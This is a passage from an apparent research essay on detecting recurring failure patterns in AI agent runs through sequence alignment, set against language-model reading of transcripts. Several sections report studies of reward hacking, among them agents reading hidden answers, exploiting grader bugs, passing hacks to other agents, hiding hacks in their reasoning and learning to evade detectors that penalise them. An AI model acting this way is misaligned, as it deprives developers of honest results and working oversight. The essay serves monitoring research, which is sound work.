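Training may matter too. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that this process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection. Leaving aside changes that don't come from selection, it is:

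```
change in a trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward
```

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when runs with the trait get more reward on average than runs without it. If the reward and the trait are each 0 or 1, the right-hand side is the trait's share of rewarded runs minus its share of all runs. For the copied solutions, that is 42.84 − 12.33, or about 30.5 percentage points. A round of training that kept only rewarded runs would therefore raise copying from 12% to 43%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and Zhang and colleagues removed the copies from the environment, but any developer who left such copies in place would push their model toward copying.

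Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. Working out what any grader checks can earn reward in every environment, whereas a trick that beats one grader helps only when that grader is used. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

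The evidence from trained models is mixed. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader over its users and developers as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model, but didn't find the effect. Even if the prediction is right, agents that share the aim of finding out what the grader checks could pursue it through many different sequences of steps, so they could converge on the strategy without sharing a motif.

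### The same opportunity, different hacks

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided the labelling problem by planting the hacks themselves. They gave agents text games such as Wordle along with a mock file system. Depending on the game, this held the hidden answer, source code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's private instructions. A program recorded whether the agent used them. The table gives the share of runs with each hack for five of the 12 models:

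| Model | Reads the answer | Exploits the bug | Reads the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% |
| Mean of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% |

Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to hack in one setting doesn't predict what it does in another. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the first two columns is 0.01. But each model had at most 25 runs with a bug to exploit, so a true rate of 36% could easily show up as 20% or 50%. Noise that large could hide a moderate relationship. Some agents may also have opened a file out of curiosity or hit the bug by accident.

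Most models hacked more as the games got harder. A hacking motif, like a failure motif, could therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the task, so it also needs to be checked by comparing runs of the same task.

An agent that has hacked once seems more likely to hack again. In a separate test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", though an agent that remembers where the answers are doesn't need to find them again. The first hack would involve searching the files, while later ones could go straight to the answer, so a motif built from first hacks might miss later ones. Games in the same run also aren't independent, so ten hacked games are closer to one piece of evidence than to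 ten.

Models trained in the same way can also learn different hacks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave four open models documents describing how the test software works, then trained them on coding tasks with the same flawed grader. All four learned to hack. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B mainly ended the test program before it could record a failure, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly changed how the program reported its results. Both hacks only required the agent to write and submit code, so they could easily produce the same string of actions and look like one recurring motif.

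Hu and colleagues' labels would suit a search for motifs. They counted a run as a hack only if the code contained a known trick, passed the ordinary grader and failed a stricter one. The agents' own accounts would have been much less reliable, since Llama's and Gemma's written reasoning hid or disguised nearly all of their hacks.

### Can one agent pick up a hack from another?

Hu and colleagues then used two of the trained models as sources. They showed code that a source had written for other tasks to 14 target models that had not been through this training, and asked the targets to solve new tasks. With ten examples from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the share of submissions that hacked the grader was:

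| Target | Hacked submissions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 | Under 1% |

The hack from Gemma-3-12B spread much less, reaching at most 19% with ten examples. Hu and colleagues think its code looked unrelated to the task, while the Qwen model's looked like ordinary test files that a programmer might reuse. Weak targets may have been unable to copy the trick, but that can't explain why GPT-5.5, a strong model, almost never copied it.

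They also built chains in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing code. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally made the hack less common. On tasks the models found hard, the hack often survived after its original source was gone. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, both the hack and the comments justifying it became more common, and the comments became more persuasive.

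If two agent systems have worked on the same code, a hack found in both may have started in one of them, so it shouldn't count as two independent cases when judging recurrence. Researchers would need to know what each agent had read before the hack, as well as which model and harness it used.

### What happens when a detector becomes a penalty?

A developer with a reliable hacking motif might want to use it in training, by lowering the reward of every run that matches it. Nobody appears to have tried this with a motif, but researchers have experimented with other detectors.

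In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model also had to return the test for its own answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing a rule from the test, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. Their detector caught every case of the first hack and none of the others. The model used the first hack in most runs when detected hacks were not penalised. Adding a penalty eliminated that hack, but the model then removed the rule in about 26% of runs, up from 1.6% before this training, and the detector would have missed all of these cases. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

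A model can learn to evade a detector without intending to hide anything. In one of the paper's simpler tests, a small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and the flawed reward gave a bonus for any of four filler words. The detector recognised three of them. When training penalised those three, the model learned to use the fourth consistently, because the penalty reduced the reward for the others.

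A motif detector would miss every hack that follows the order of honest work. Penalising R A E P S could therefore make copying rarer but hollow implementations more common, and these are already the largest category in *Terminal Wrench*. The same problem arose earlier with metamorphic viruses, which changed the code that scanners looked for but kept their function.

Careful detector design can prevent evasion. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that Qwen3-4B learned to evade even highly accurate detectors in a coding environment by exploiting their systematic errors. Detectors suppressed hacking more strongly when they gave the model more to learn from, but the model also evaded them more often. The researchers used these findings to design better detectors for medical chat and biography writing, where hacking fell from 70–100%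 to 0%.

Ward and colleagues found a way to use a detector without changing the reward. They add two small sets of parameters to the model. Training on runs that the detector flags can change only one set, which the developers delete after training. Since a flag doesn't lower the reward, the model gains nothing by avoiding the detector. In the puzzle experiment, this cut hacking of all kinds to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The detector there was a simple rule, so a motif might also work if it flagged enough hacks for the deleted parameters to absorb the behaviour.

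A more cautious option is to keep some motifs out of training. If a penalty reduces the hacks it targets but matches to the withheld motifs become more common, the agent has probably switched to other hacks rather than stopped hacking. Withheld motifs can't detect a switch to hollow implementations, though, so developers would also need a stricter grader or people to read a sample of the code.

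## How does alignment compare with having a language model read the transcripts?

The main alternative to alignment is to read the runs and describe what went wrong. People can do this for a few hundred runs, and language models can do it for thousands. Readers don't need the runs encoded in an alphabet, so they can tell a real repair from a superficial one even when both would be encoded as the same string. They can also explain a failure in terms a developer can act on. Alignment is therefore worth using only if it finds or measures something that readers miss, or does so more cheaply or reliably.

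### Categories from human readers

The best-known list of agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). For the paper, six experts read 150 runs from five multi-agent frameworks. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label incidents as they read, group the labels, and keep revising the groups until new material adds nothing.

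This produced 14 failure modes covering poor specification, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. Examples include repeating a step, stopping too early, and verifying incorrectly. The human coders agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88), and OpenAI's o1 model agreed with them nearly as well (0.77). Using the model then made it possible to label 1,642 runs from seven frameworks.

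These figures are much higher than the 0.44 that Gao and colleagues measured for their 46 sub-actions. But it is easier to agree that a run contains a repeated step somewhere than to agree on a label for every phrase in it. A MAST label also doesn't record what came before or after.

The labels also appear in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents on diagnostic tasks and found that the label "incorrect verification" best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, that label appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

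A fixed list also makes new kinds of failure hard to notice. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that act for different people and keep private information. Three MAST modes couldn't occur in that setting, and some of the failures had no counterpart in MAST. In *CocoaBench* (2026), a model that sorted failures into a fixed list could answer "other", but did so in fewer than 0.5% of runs. It had been instructed to choose a listed category even for a partial match, so the low figure isn't good evidence that the list was complete.

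### Letting a model write the categories

AutoTraceGT automates grounded theory. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, describe four steps:

1. A model reads one run in chunks of 50 messages. It writes short codes for what the agent did, each with a location and a quotation, and carries a memo from one chunk to the next.
2. After a batch of 30 runs, a second model groups the codes into categories and notes how the categories are related.
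3. A third model compares these with the existing list and merges them where it can. The process stops when new categories make up less than a fifth of the changes for two batches in a row.
4. A fourth model picks a central category and writes an account of how the others relate to it.

Lu and colleagues compared the results with categories that experts had made from failed runs on three benchmarks:

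| Benchmark | Failed runs | Expert categories recovered | Recovered by a single reading pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 100 | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 50 | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 50 | 90.9% | 63.6% |

GPT-5 decided which categories matched. Two people checked 100 of its decisions, and most of their disagreements were over matches that they accepted and GPT-5 had rejected. None of the recovery rates corresponds to a whole number of the 15, 11 or 10 expert categories listed, so the rates can't be simple shares of those categories and are probably best treated as approximate.

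*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, puts more effort into testing what it finds. "Scout" agents read a small sample of runs and suggest patterns. An "investigator" then turns one suggestion into a feature that a model can extract from every run, and compares how often the feature occurs in successes and failures. Only confirmed patterns go into the report, with a count and examples. This resembles the usual advice to search for patterns in one part of the data and test them in another, except that the investigators' data include the runs that prompted the suggestion.

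A third approach is to have a language model describe each failure, then embed and cluster the descriptions. In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) tested 12 models on long bioinformatics analyses. For each failed attempt, Claude Opus 5 wrote a short narrative, then rewrote it without the task details to describe how the answer differed from the correct one. An embedding model turned these descriptions into vectors, and a clustering program grouped those in dense regions and left the rest ungrouped. Opus 5 named each group in a separate call, and Shaked and Nagisetty edited the names by hand.

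This gave 12 failure modes, such as replacing the specified statistical filter with one of the agent's own, or writing a whole answer from memory. These cover 42% of the failed attempts. Most of the other failures occurred only once, and similarly, most of ProbeAgent's groups contained a single failure. The groups also describe wrong answers rather than the steps that led to them, so one group could contain many different sequences of steps.

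Embedding short descriptions may work better than embedding whole runs. *EAGER* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 45 runs, five for each of nine questions, and used two standard embedding models to find the runs most similar to each one. The ten nearest runs included 13% of the true matches with one model and 22% with the other. Picking ten runs at random would have found about 23%, so the results raise doubts about the test as well as the embeddings.

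### Grouping tasks without reading anything

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. It represents each task by 18 pass/fail results, one per model, plus an embedding of the task's text that is given a small weight. Tasks with similar representations go into the same cluster. Grouping 1,253 hard questions from six benchmarks this way produced 25 clusters, most of which mixed questions from several benchmarks.

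Saban predicted which clusters a new model would fail by rebuilding the clusters without that model and copying the results of the most similar remaining model. The AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. This shows that models share failures in a predictable way, but it doesn't show what they did wrong. Tasks may also be in the same cluster because they are equally hard. About two-thirds of the questions count as universal failures, and any two tasks that every model fails have identical rows, whatever the reasons for the failures.

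Saban also tested whether the clusters could be due to chance by shuffling each model's results across tasks. None of 1,000 shuffles produced clusters as compact as the real ones. But the test kept the original cluster labels, which were fitted to the real data, so the shuffled data were almost bound to fit worse. Reclustering each shuffled dataset would have been fairer.

FailureScope could still help choose which failed runs to align. It would need many agents to have attempted the same tasks, but over half of the entries in Saban's table were missing and had to be filled with averages.

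### What can each method see?

A language model has a large advantage over alignment in recognizing what an agent's actions mean. In a company post on Insights Generator, Manglik, Chatrath and Xue (2026) describe 17 spreadsheet runs in which the agent tried to fix a problem by using the same setting, `fullCalcOnLoad=True`. The setting had no effect, and all 17 runs failed. An alignment program would record 17 ordinary edits unless someone had already given that setting its own symbol.

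On AppWorld, a set of tasks that use simulated apps, 50 of 51 failed runs ended with the agent marking the task complete. In 96% of the failures, the agent checked only whether a call to the app had succeeded, not whether the task was done. A string would normally record that as a check, so the run would look more careful than it was.

A language model can also handle gaps and missing steps. In AutoTraceGT's analysis of web tasks, clicking a visible control was associated with success, but clicking one and then finishing without verification was associated with failure. This is close to the error in the three invented runs, and the model found it without anyone choosing a gap penalty. But if the relevant steps are in different chunks of a long run, the model has to rely on its memo to connect them.

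Alignment has most to offer when testing claims about the order of behaviours. Lu and colleagues conclude that successful web agents verify *between* acting and finishing, but their statistical test used only whether behaviours occurred in the same run. An agent that checked something before acting would have the same features as one that checked afterwards. A profile HMM could test the claim about order if its states penalised a passing check anywhere other than between acting and finishing.

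Models that read runs have weaknesses too. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists favoring longer runs and failing to detect calls to tools that don't exist or calls with wrong arguments. A program can check for both kinds of bad call exactly, given a list of tools and the correct argument values.

Reading seems clearly better so far at finding unexpected behaviours. AutoTraceGT produced 17 categories that the experts' lists lacked. Two reviewers judged all 17 to be real behaviours and 14 to be related to failure. In one category, the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. Alignment can find a sequence that nobody thought to look for, but only if the alphabet already distinguishes its steps.

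### Cost, repeatability and error rates

Alignment takes very little computation once the strings exist. Comparing every pair among 10,000 runs of 50 steps requires filling about 125 billion table cells, which should take an ordinary computer minutes. Searching the same runs with one ten-step profile takes about 15 million cells.

Having a language model read the transcripts can be cheap. With GPT-5-mini, AutoTraceGT produced a full set of categories for $0.74–1.91, or about one cent per run. Insights Generator is more thorough, but its reports averaged $44 and 48 minutes each on two benchmarks and about $174 on a third with much longer runs. Switching to a cheaper open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, lowered the cost to $8–19. Price alone is therefore a weak argument for alignment, except perhaps for a monitor that has to score every step of every run.

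Alignment appears more repeatable than having a language model read the transcripts. The same strings and settings always give the same pairwise alignment, although training a profile HMM from a random start may produce different results. With AutoTraceGT, repeated analyses of different runs from the same source produced lists with an average similarity of 0.92, but unrelated lists scored about 0.79, so the 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds.

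Even a model set to give its most likely answer can give a different verdict after the software that runs it is updated. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same prompts before and after such an update. The verdict stayed the same on 289 of 400 runs when the model was given only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and on 392 when it was given every step and had to check each one.

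Alignment can also attach an E-value to a match, while a language model's reading has no equivalent. A developer has to estimate the reader's false-alarm rate by testing it on many good runs. Mohammadi's step-checking model flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of its alarms would then be correct. An E-value covers only chance matches, though, so a developer still needs a set of good runs to find out how often an alignment alarm means failure.

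### Using both

A natural way to combine the two methods is to have a language model label each step and then align the labels. The model would distinguish real checks from empty ones, and the alignment would compare the order of the labels. Gao and colleagues have built the labeling step with Act-ONOMY.

A profile HMM is robust to random labelling errors. If every run in a family has the same action in one column, and that action makes up 20% of all steps, a perfect labeller would give the column a score of 2.3 bits. The score would fall to 2.1 bits with a labeller that is right 86% of the time, and to 1.3 bits with one that is right 48% of the time.

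Systematic errors are worse because they can create a false motif. If a model tends to label the last check before a failure as "weak" because it has seen how the run ended, then "weak check, finish" will appear in failed runs from every agent. An E-value gives no protection, since the errors aren't due to chance. When Lu and colleagues used their categories to predict failure, they hid the outcomes from the labelling model as a precaution and showed it only the first half of each run. A labeller for alignment could label each step without seeing the later ones.

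Asking the same model several times won't remove such errors either. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three answers, and for one type of fault, all three answers had missed the fault in most of the cases where the vote missed it. Labels from a second model, preferably from another company, would be a better check.

A cheaper hybrid would reverse the order, using alignment to pick out similar stretches and a model to read only those. But the model would miss failures that the alphabet doesn't represent.

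### How could anyone score the contest?

Biologists could compare their tools fairly because they could check the results against protein structure, which the tools didn't use. Proteins with a common ancestor often keep the same three-dimensional shape long after their sequences have diverged, so experts can identify distant relatives from structure and then test whether a program finds them from sequence alone. Park and colleagues used this test in 1998 and found that profile methods detected about three times as many distant relatives as pairwise comparison.

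Agent research has no such independent answer key. MAST labels come from readers, so testing alignment against them would show only whether it agrees with reading. A grader's verdict is more independent, but it doesn't show which failed runs should be grouped together.

One alternative is to measure whether the findings are useful. Manglik and colleagues gave engineers a report on a spreadsheet agent and 90 minutes to improve its harness. The pass rate rose from 27.0% to an average of 57.4% for six engineers with an Insights Generator report, and to 43.2% for six with a report from Claude Code agents that lacked Insights Generator's data tools. On a harder benchmark, neither group moved far from the starting score of 19.4%. An alignment report could be tested the same way, but a real pattern that nobody knows how to fix would score badly.

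### Planting faults on purpose

The closest substitute for protein structures is to insert known faults into runs. Environments with a planted hack do something similar for reward hacking, except that the agent decides whether to use the hack.

Mohammadi built a simulated refund desk with seven tools and a script that always follows the correct procedure. To make each faulty run, a program changed one step of a correct run and replayed it, so every faulty run had a matching correct one. The test set had 50 runs for each of six faults, plus 100 runs without faults. The last column below is a judgement about a string that records only tool names, and isn't part of Mohammadi's results.

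| Planted fault | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by a model checking each step | Visible in the tool names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | 100% | 100% | No |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 100% | 100% | No |
| Stops early | 100% | 96% | Yes |
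| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 18% | No |

The clean twins matter because a detection rate alone can mislead. An 8-billion-parameter model caught 99% of the faults, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. When the larger model saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 34–76% of the faults in four categories where the fault didn't change the reply, but it flagged the clean twins equally often, so it wasn't detecting the faults.

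A test like this could compare alignment and reading directly, since it gives the exact location of each fault and a matching run without it. But it can badly overstate how well a method based on sequence will work. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that required tools to be called in the standard sequence. It caught all 50 repeated order lookups and raised no false alarms on the clean scripted runs. When a real model ran the refund desk, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the main rules had passed. Some of those runs may contain faults that the main rules can't detect, but the rule probably flagged them mainly because real agents vary the sequence harmlessly and the script never does. An alignment built on the scripted runs would have the same problem.

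Having a language model read the transcripts also worked less well on real runs. In a later test, the step-checking model caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops, but only 6 of the 13 early stops by the real agent. The seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved, and none of the planted ones ended that way.

Planted faults have another drawback for a motif search. If one program inserts the same error into every run, the runs will share a motif because of that program. Finding that motif would test the search software, but it wouldn't show whether independent agents make the same mistake.

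A better test might be to plant the cause of a failure and let each agent react. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can delay or drop messages, make tools time out, or return malformed output while agents are working. Researchers could give several agent systems the same timeout and see whether their next steps align better than in undisturbed runs. They would know which runs had the timeout, but the agents would still produce the sequences themselves. This test would cover only failures with an outside trigger, though, and many important failures begin with the agent's own false assumption.

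### Has anyone compared them on the same runs?

No published study appears to have used sequence alignment and also had a language model read the same agent runs. The closest comparison is in *Insights Generator*, where Manglik and colleagues tried four statistical methods that tested or clustered 40–60 hand-made features of each run, or looked for elements associated with failure. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote reports from the methods' results or from the runs they selected. These reports lost all 48 head-to-head comparisons with Insights Generator.

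That is discouraging for methods that don't have a language model read the transcripts, but the judge was itself a language model choosing the better report. It rewarded clear explanations, which statistics don't provide, and didn't check whether the patterns were real. Manglik and colleagues also don't describe any of the four methods as aligning sequences.

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) makes a simpler comparison, using only failed runs. A version that used status information and no language model caught 56.8% of 44 failures in one set and 31.0% of 29 in another, fewer than every version with a model. Without successful runs, the comparison can't show how many false alarms any version would raise. Alignment might do better than status checks, which ignore most of what a sequence contains, but nobody has measured by how much.

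## Where does the comparison with biology mislead?

When two proteins align well, biologists usually conclude that they are homologous, meaning they descend from a common ancestor. Much of the value of an alignment comes from that conclusion. Lesnard (2006), in *Optimal Matching and Social Sciences*, describes it as a way to avoid slow and costly experiments, because if biologists know what one protein does, they can infer that its relatives probably do something similar.

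Two agent runs can align as well as two related biological sequences without having a common ancestor, so the same alignment score wouldn't support the same conclusions.

### Why would two agents share a motif?

There are at least four explanations, and they make different predictions about a new system:

| Why agents share the motif | Which new systems should show it | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
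| They come from the same base model | Other models built on that base, in any harness | Retraining, or a different base |
| Their developers used similar training data, or trained one model on another's outputs (distillation) | Models trained on the same material, whichever company made them | Different training data |
| They run in the same harness | Any model in that harness | A change to the harness |
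| The same shortcut pays off for all of them (convergence) | Any agent that can find the shortcut, wherever it works | Closing the shortcut |

Sequence alignment has trouble with convergence even in biology. Chymotrypsin and subtilisin, two enzymes that cut proteins, evolved separately to use the same three amino acids. But these occur in a different order in each enzyme, so an alignment can't match all three. Sequences with a common ancestor tend to keep the same order, but convergent ones share an order only if their function requires it, as it did for the malware families. Agents that converge on the same mistake may therefore have no motif in common.

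If they do have one, though, convergence is the most useful explanation for someone building a monitor. We can infer little about other base models from a motif inherited from one, but a motif that arose separately in several systems may well arise in the next.

The best evidence that unrelated agents act alike comes from *Agent Behavior Maps* by Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026). They recorded 500 runs of simulated household tasks and calculated how likely each of 100 open models was to take each recorded action. Models with similar probabilities are neighbours on their map. They then ran all 100 models on other tasks and compared the action sequences by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. By this measure, a model's five nearest neighbours on the map were 0.88 standard deviations closer to it than the remaining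 models. The gap was 0.60 when they considered only neighbours from other model families, and still 0.31 after they adjusted for success rate and size.

Edit distance is a simple form of global alignment, so this is a fairly large test of alignment on agent runs. However, Fujikawa and colleagues didn't analyze failed runs separately or build profiles, and the adjusted effect was weak in the three other environments they tried. Their result also doesn't distinguish convergence from undisclosed distillation.

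They had more success separating the model's effects from the harness's. They put 12 models in 12 versions of a harness and measured how each added component, such as a planning step, moved a model on the map. On customer-service tasks, adding up the moves for two components gave nearly the right direction for the two together (a median cosine of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). On household tasks the figure was only 0.63. They didn't analyse whether a component moves different models in the same direction, which we would need to know to predict that a harness will cause the same motif in a new model.

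### Family trees of language models

Some models do have ancestors in a fairly literal sense. Developers often fine-tune a model with public weights, which means training it further for a new purpose. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One family that began with an IBM model had 147 members over five generations.

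Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, such as their licences, languages and intended tasks. Related models were more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than a parent and its child. This was because changes were fast and tended to go in the same direction, for example from many languages to English only.

If a parent lacks a trait and both its children acquire it independently, someone who sees only the children will probably conclude that they inherited it. For example, two developers could take the same base model that runs its checks, fine-tune it with similar rewards, and both end up with an agent that skips them. The motif would then be convergence within a family.

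Records of which models are related are also incomplete. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of those times. Each question had three wrong answers, so it's hard to believe that the models are unrelated, though Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that they are related.

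Researchers can partly recover how models are related from the text they produce. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) matches each model to the one with the most similar outputs, which identifies the right family for 59.5% of 163 models, compared with 18.4% by chance. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a tree that generally follows the known history, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. But a tree with one parent per model can't represent a merged model, which has several parents, or a model distilled from another company's model.

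### Related models aren't independent witnesses

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented correlations between marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have copied their customs from one another or inherited them from a common source. If so, Tylor had counted the same case many times. Social scientists call this Galton's problem. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein made the same point about species in 1985 and showed how to correct for shared ancestry with a family tree.

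Suppose eight models come from two base models, four from each. The four from the first base all show a motif and fail often, while the four from the second all lack it and fail rarely. If the models were independent, the motif would match frequent failure this perfectly by chance only once in 70 times. But a single difference between the two bases could produce the whole pattern, and any other trait that separates the bases would fit the failures equally well.

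Felsenstein's solution was to compare relatives with each other, because any difference between them arose after they split. For agents, this means finding pairs of models built from the same base in which only one shows the motif, and checking whether that one fails more often. Ten such pairs, each from a different base, would be much better evidence than 20 models from two bases.

Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that giving each language family its own baseline only partly corrects for this, because it ignores the structure within families. Methods that use the full tree do better, but trees based on shared word origins can't connect different language families. Fine-tuning records stop at the base model, so they also can't show how a GPT model relates to a Claude model.

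That is a serious gap, because models from different families also share many errors. In Kim and colleagues' largest dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate and a shared architecture added about 8, so most of the agreement has some other source. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), the results of 17 models that answer questions about images had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. By one measure, the 17 models together provided less information than three independent models would.

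Shared errors don't always mean shared flaws, however, because some questions are hard for any model and some wrong answers are especially plausible. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when the models were unrelated. This may be because accurate models mostly miss the trickiest questions, including some for which the answer key is wrong.

How researchers measure error can also create a correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74–0.82, and suggests similar training data, later training and architecture as causes. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the events happened, two people guessing independently with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would have errors that correlate at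 0.86.

Choosing models from different companies therefore helps less than we might hope. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

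```
P(both wrong) = p1 p2 + r × √( p1(1-p1) × p2(1-p2) )
```

Here p1 and p2 are the two error rates and r is the correlation between the errors. In one of their tests, r averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two agents each make a certain mistake on 30% of tasks, they would both make it on 9% of tasks if their errors were independent, 16.6% with the same-family correlation and 14.5% with the different-family correlation. The first term depends only on how common the mistake is, so finding it in both agents on the same task is weak evidence of a shared cause.

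These studies cover single answers rather than agent runs, where the correlation between errors may be higher or lower. Galton's problem affects what we can infer from a motif more than whether the motif is useful. A motif found only in descendants of one popular base model would still be worth monitoring for if thousands of developers use that model.

### Who decides which steps are similar?

Since nobody has a set of related agent runs from which to learn substitution scores, an analyst has to decide how similar two actions are, and the decision can determine the result. Take three runs that end in different ways:

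- edit, failing test, submit
- edit, passing test, submit
- edit, read, submit

If every substitution has the same weight, the first run is equally far from the other two. An analyst who considers all tests similar will group it with the second run, where the agent checked its work, while one who treats a passing test as special will group it with the third, where the agent also submitted without a passing test.

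Sociologists often derive substitution penalties from the data, giving lower penalties to pairs of states that frequently follow each other. Lesnard's version subtracts four transition probabilities from 4, two for the move into the current step and two for the move out of it. This doesn't suit agents, because it would treat testing and editing as nearly interchangeable just because agents alternate between them. Suppose that 80% of failing tests lead straight to an edit, 40% of edits lead to a failing test, and failing and passing tests each lead to the other 5% of the time. If these rates stay constant, the penalty is 1.6 for swapping a failing test for an edit and 3.8 for swapping it for a passing test.

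Biologists don't choose alignment scores purely from theory either. Lesnard points out that theory mainly helps them choose which alignments to count, and that they set gap penalties mostly by trial and error. *Parametric optimization of sequence alignment* (1994) mentions "considerable disagreement" about how to weight matches, mismatches and gaps in DNA and proteins. A researcher who studies agents can repeat the analysis with several sets of scores and keep only the motifs that appear every time. Profile HMMs also reduce the problem, because they estimate most of their scores from the training runs.

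The choice of letters to represent an agent's actions is harder to defend than the choice of letters for DNA. If a sequencing machine misreads a base, another laboratory can check the molecule, but there is no physical object to check when deciding whether retrying a failed command counts as verification. Researchers construct the events they compare, as Lesnard notes about careers.

Each letter in a DNA sequence stands for a molecule, but in an agent's sequence even the number of letters can depend on the tools. Deng gives SWE-agent an X for every command that opens a file, jumps to a line or scrolls. An agent that has to scroll through a long file will therefore produce a row of Xs, while an agent that reads the file in one call produces a single X. Sociologists have a similar problem with monthly career data. In *Three Narratives of Sequence Analysis* (Halpin, 2013), a year in one job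 appears as 12 identical letters, although nothing happened in most of those months.

### Order and function

The order of bases in DNA is a physical fact, but the order of steps in a log may be an accident. Some agents can send several tool calls at once, and the log lists them in whatever order the software recorded them. As with the shuffled virus code, an alignment can match only one of two swapped steps. With the scores used earlier, the swap lowers the pair's score from 4 to 0, even if it made no difference to the work.

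This problem is partly fixable. An encoder could sort simultaneous calls into a standard order before the alignment, and a coarse alphabet hides many harmless swaps, since reading file A and then file B gives the same R R as the reverse. Concurrency caused similar trouble in the business logs that Bose and van der Aalst aligned. Biologists find alignment useful even though it lacks a swap operation and stretches of DNA sometimes move. But agents' steps probably change order much more often than the parts of a gene do.

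The link between sequence and function is also weaker in agents. An amino acid has the same chemistry in every organism, but the effect of an agent's action depends on its harness. RepairAgent tests every fix and AutoCodeRover doesn't, so several fixes in a row mean different things in the two agents. Likewise, long exploration and repeated execution were associated with failure in SWE-agent but not in DunCrew.

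Different strings can also achieve the same result. Fujikawa and colleagues show 11 models all succeeding at one household task, some by a short route and others by longer ones. A researcher can allow for all this by measuring a motif's link to failure separately in each harness, but then a match in a new harness isn't enough to predict failure there.

### The sociologists' dispute

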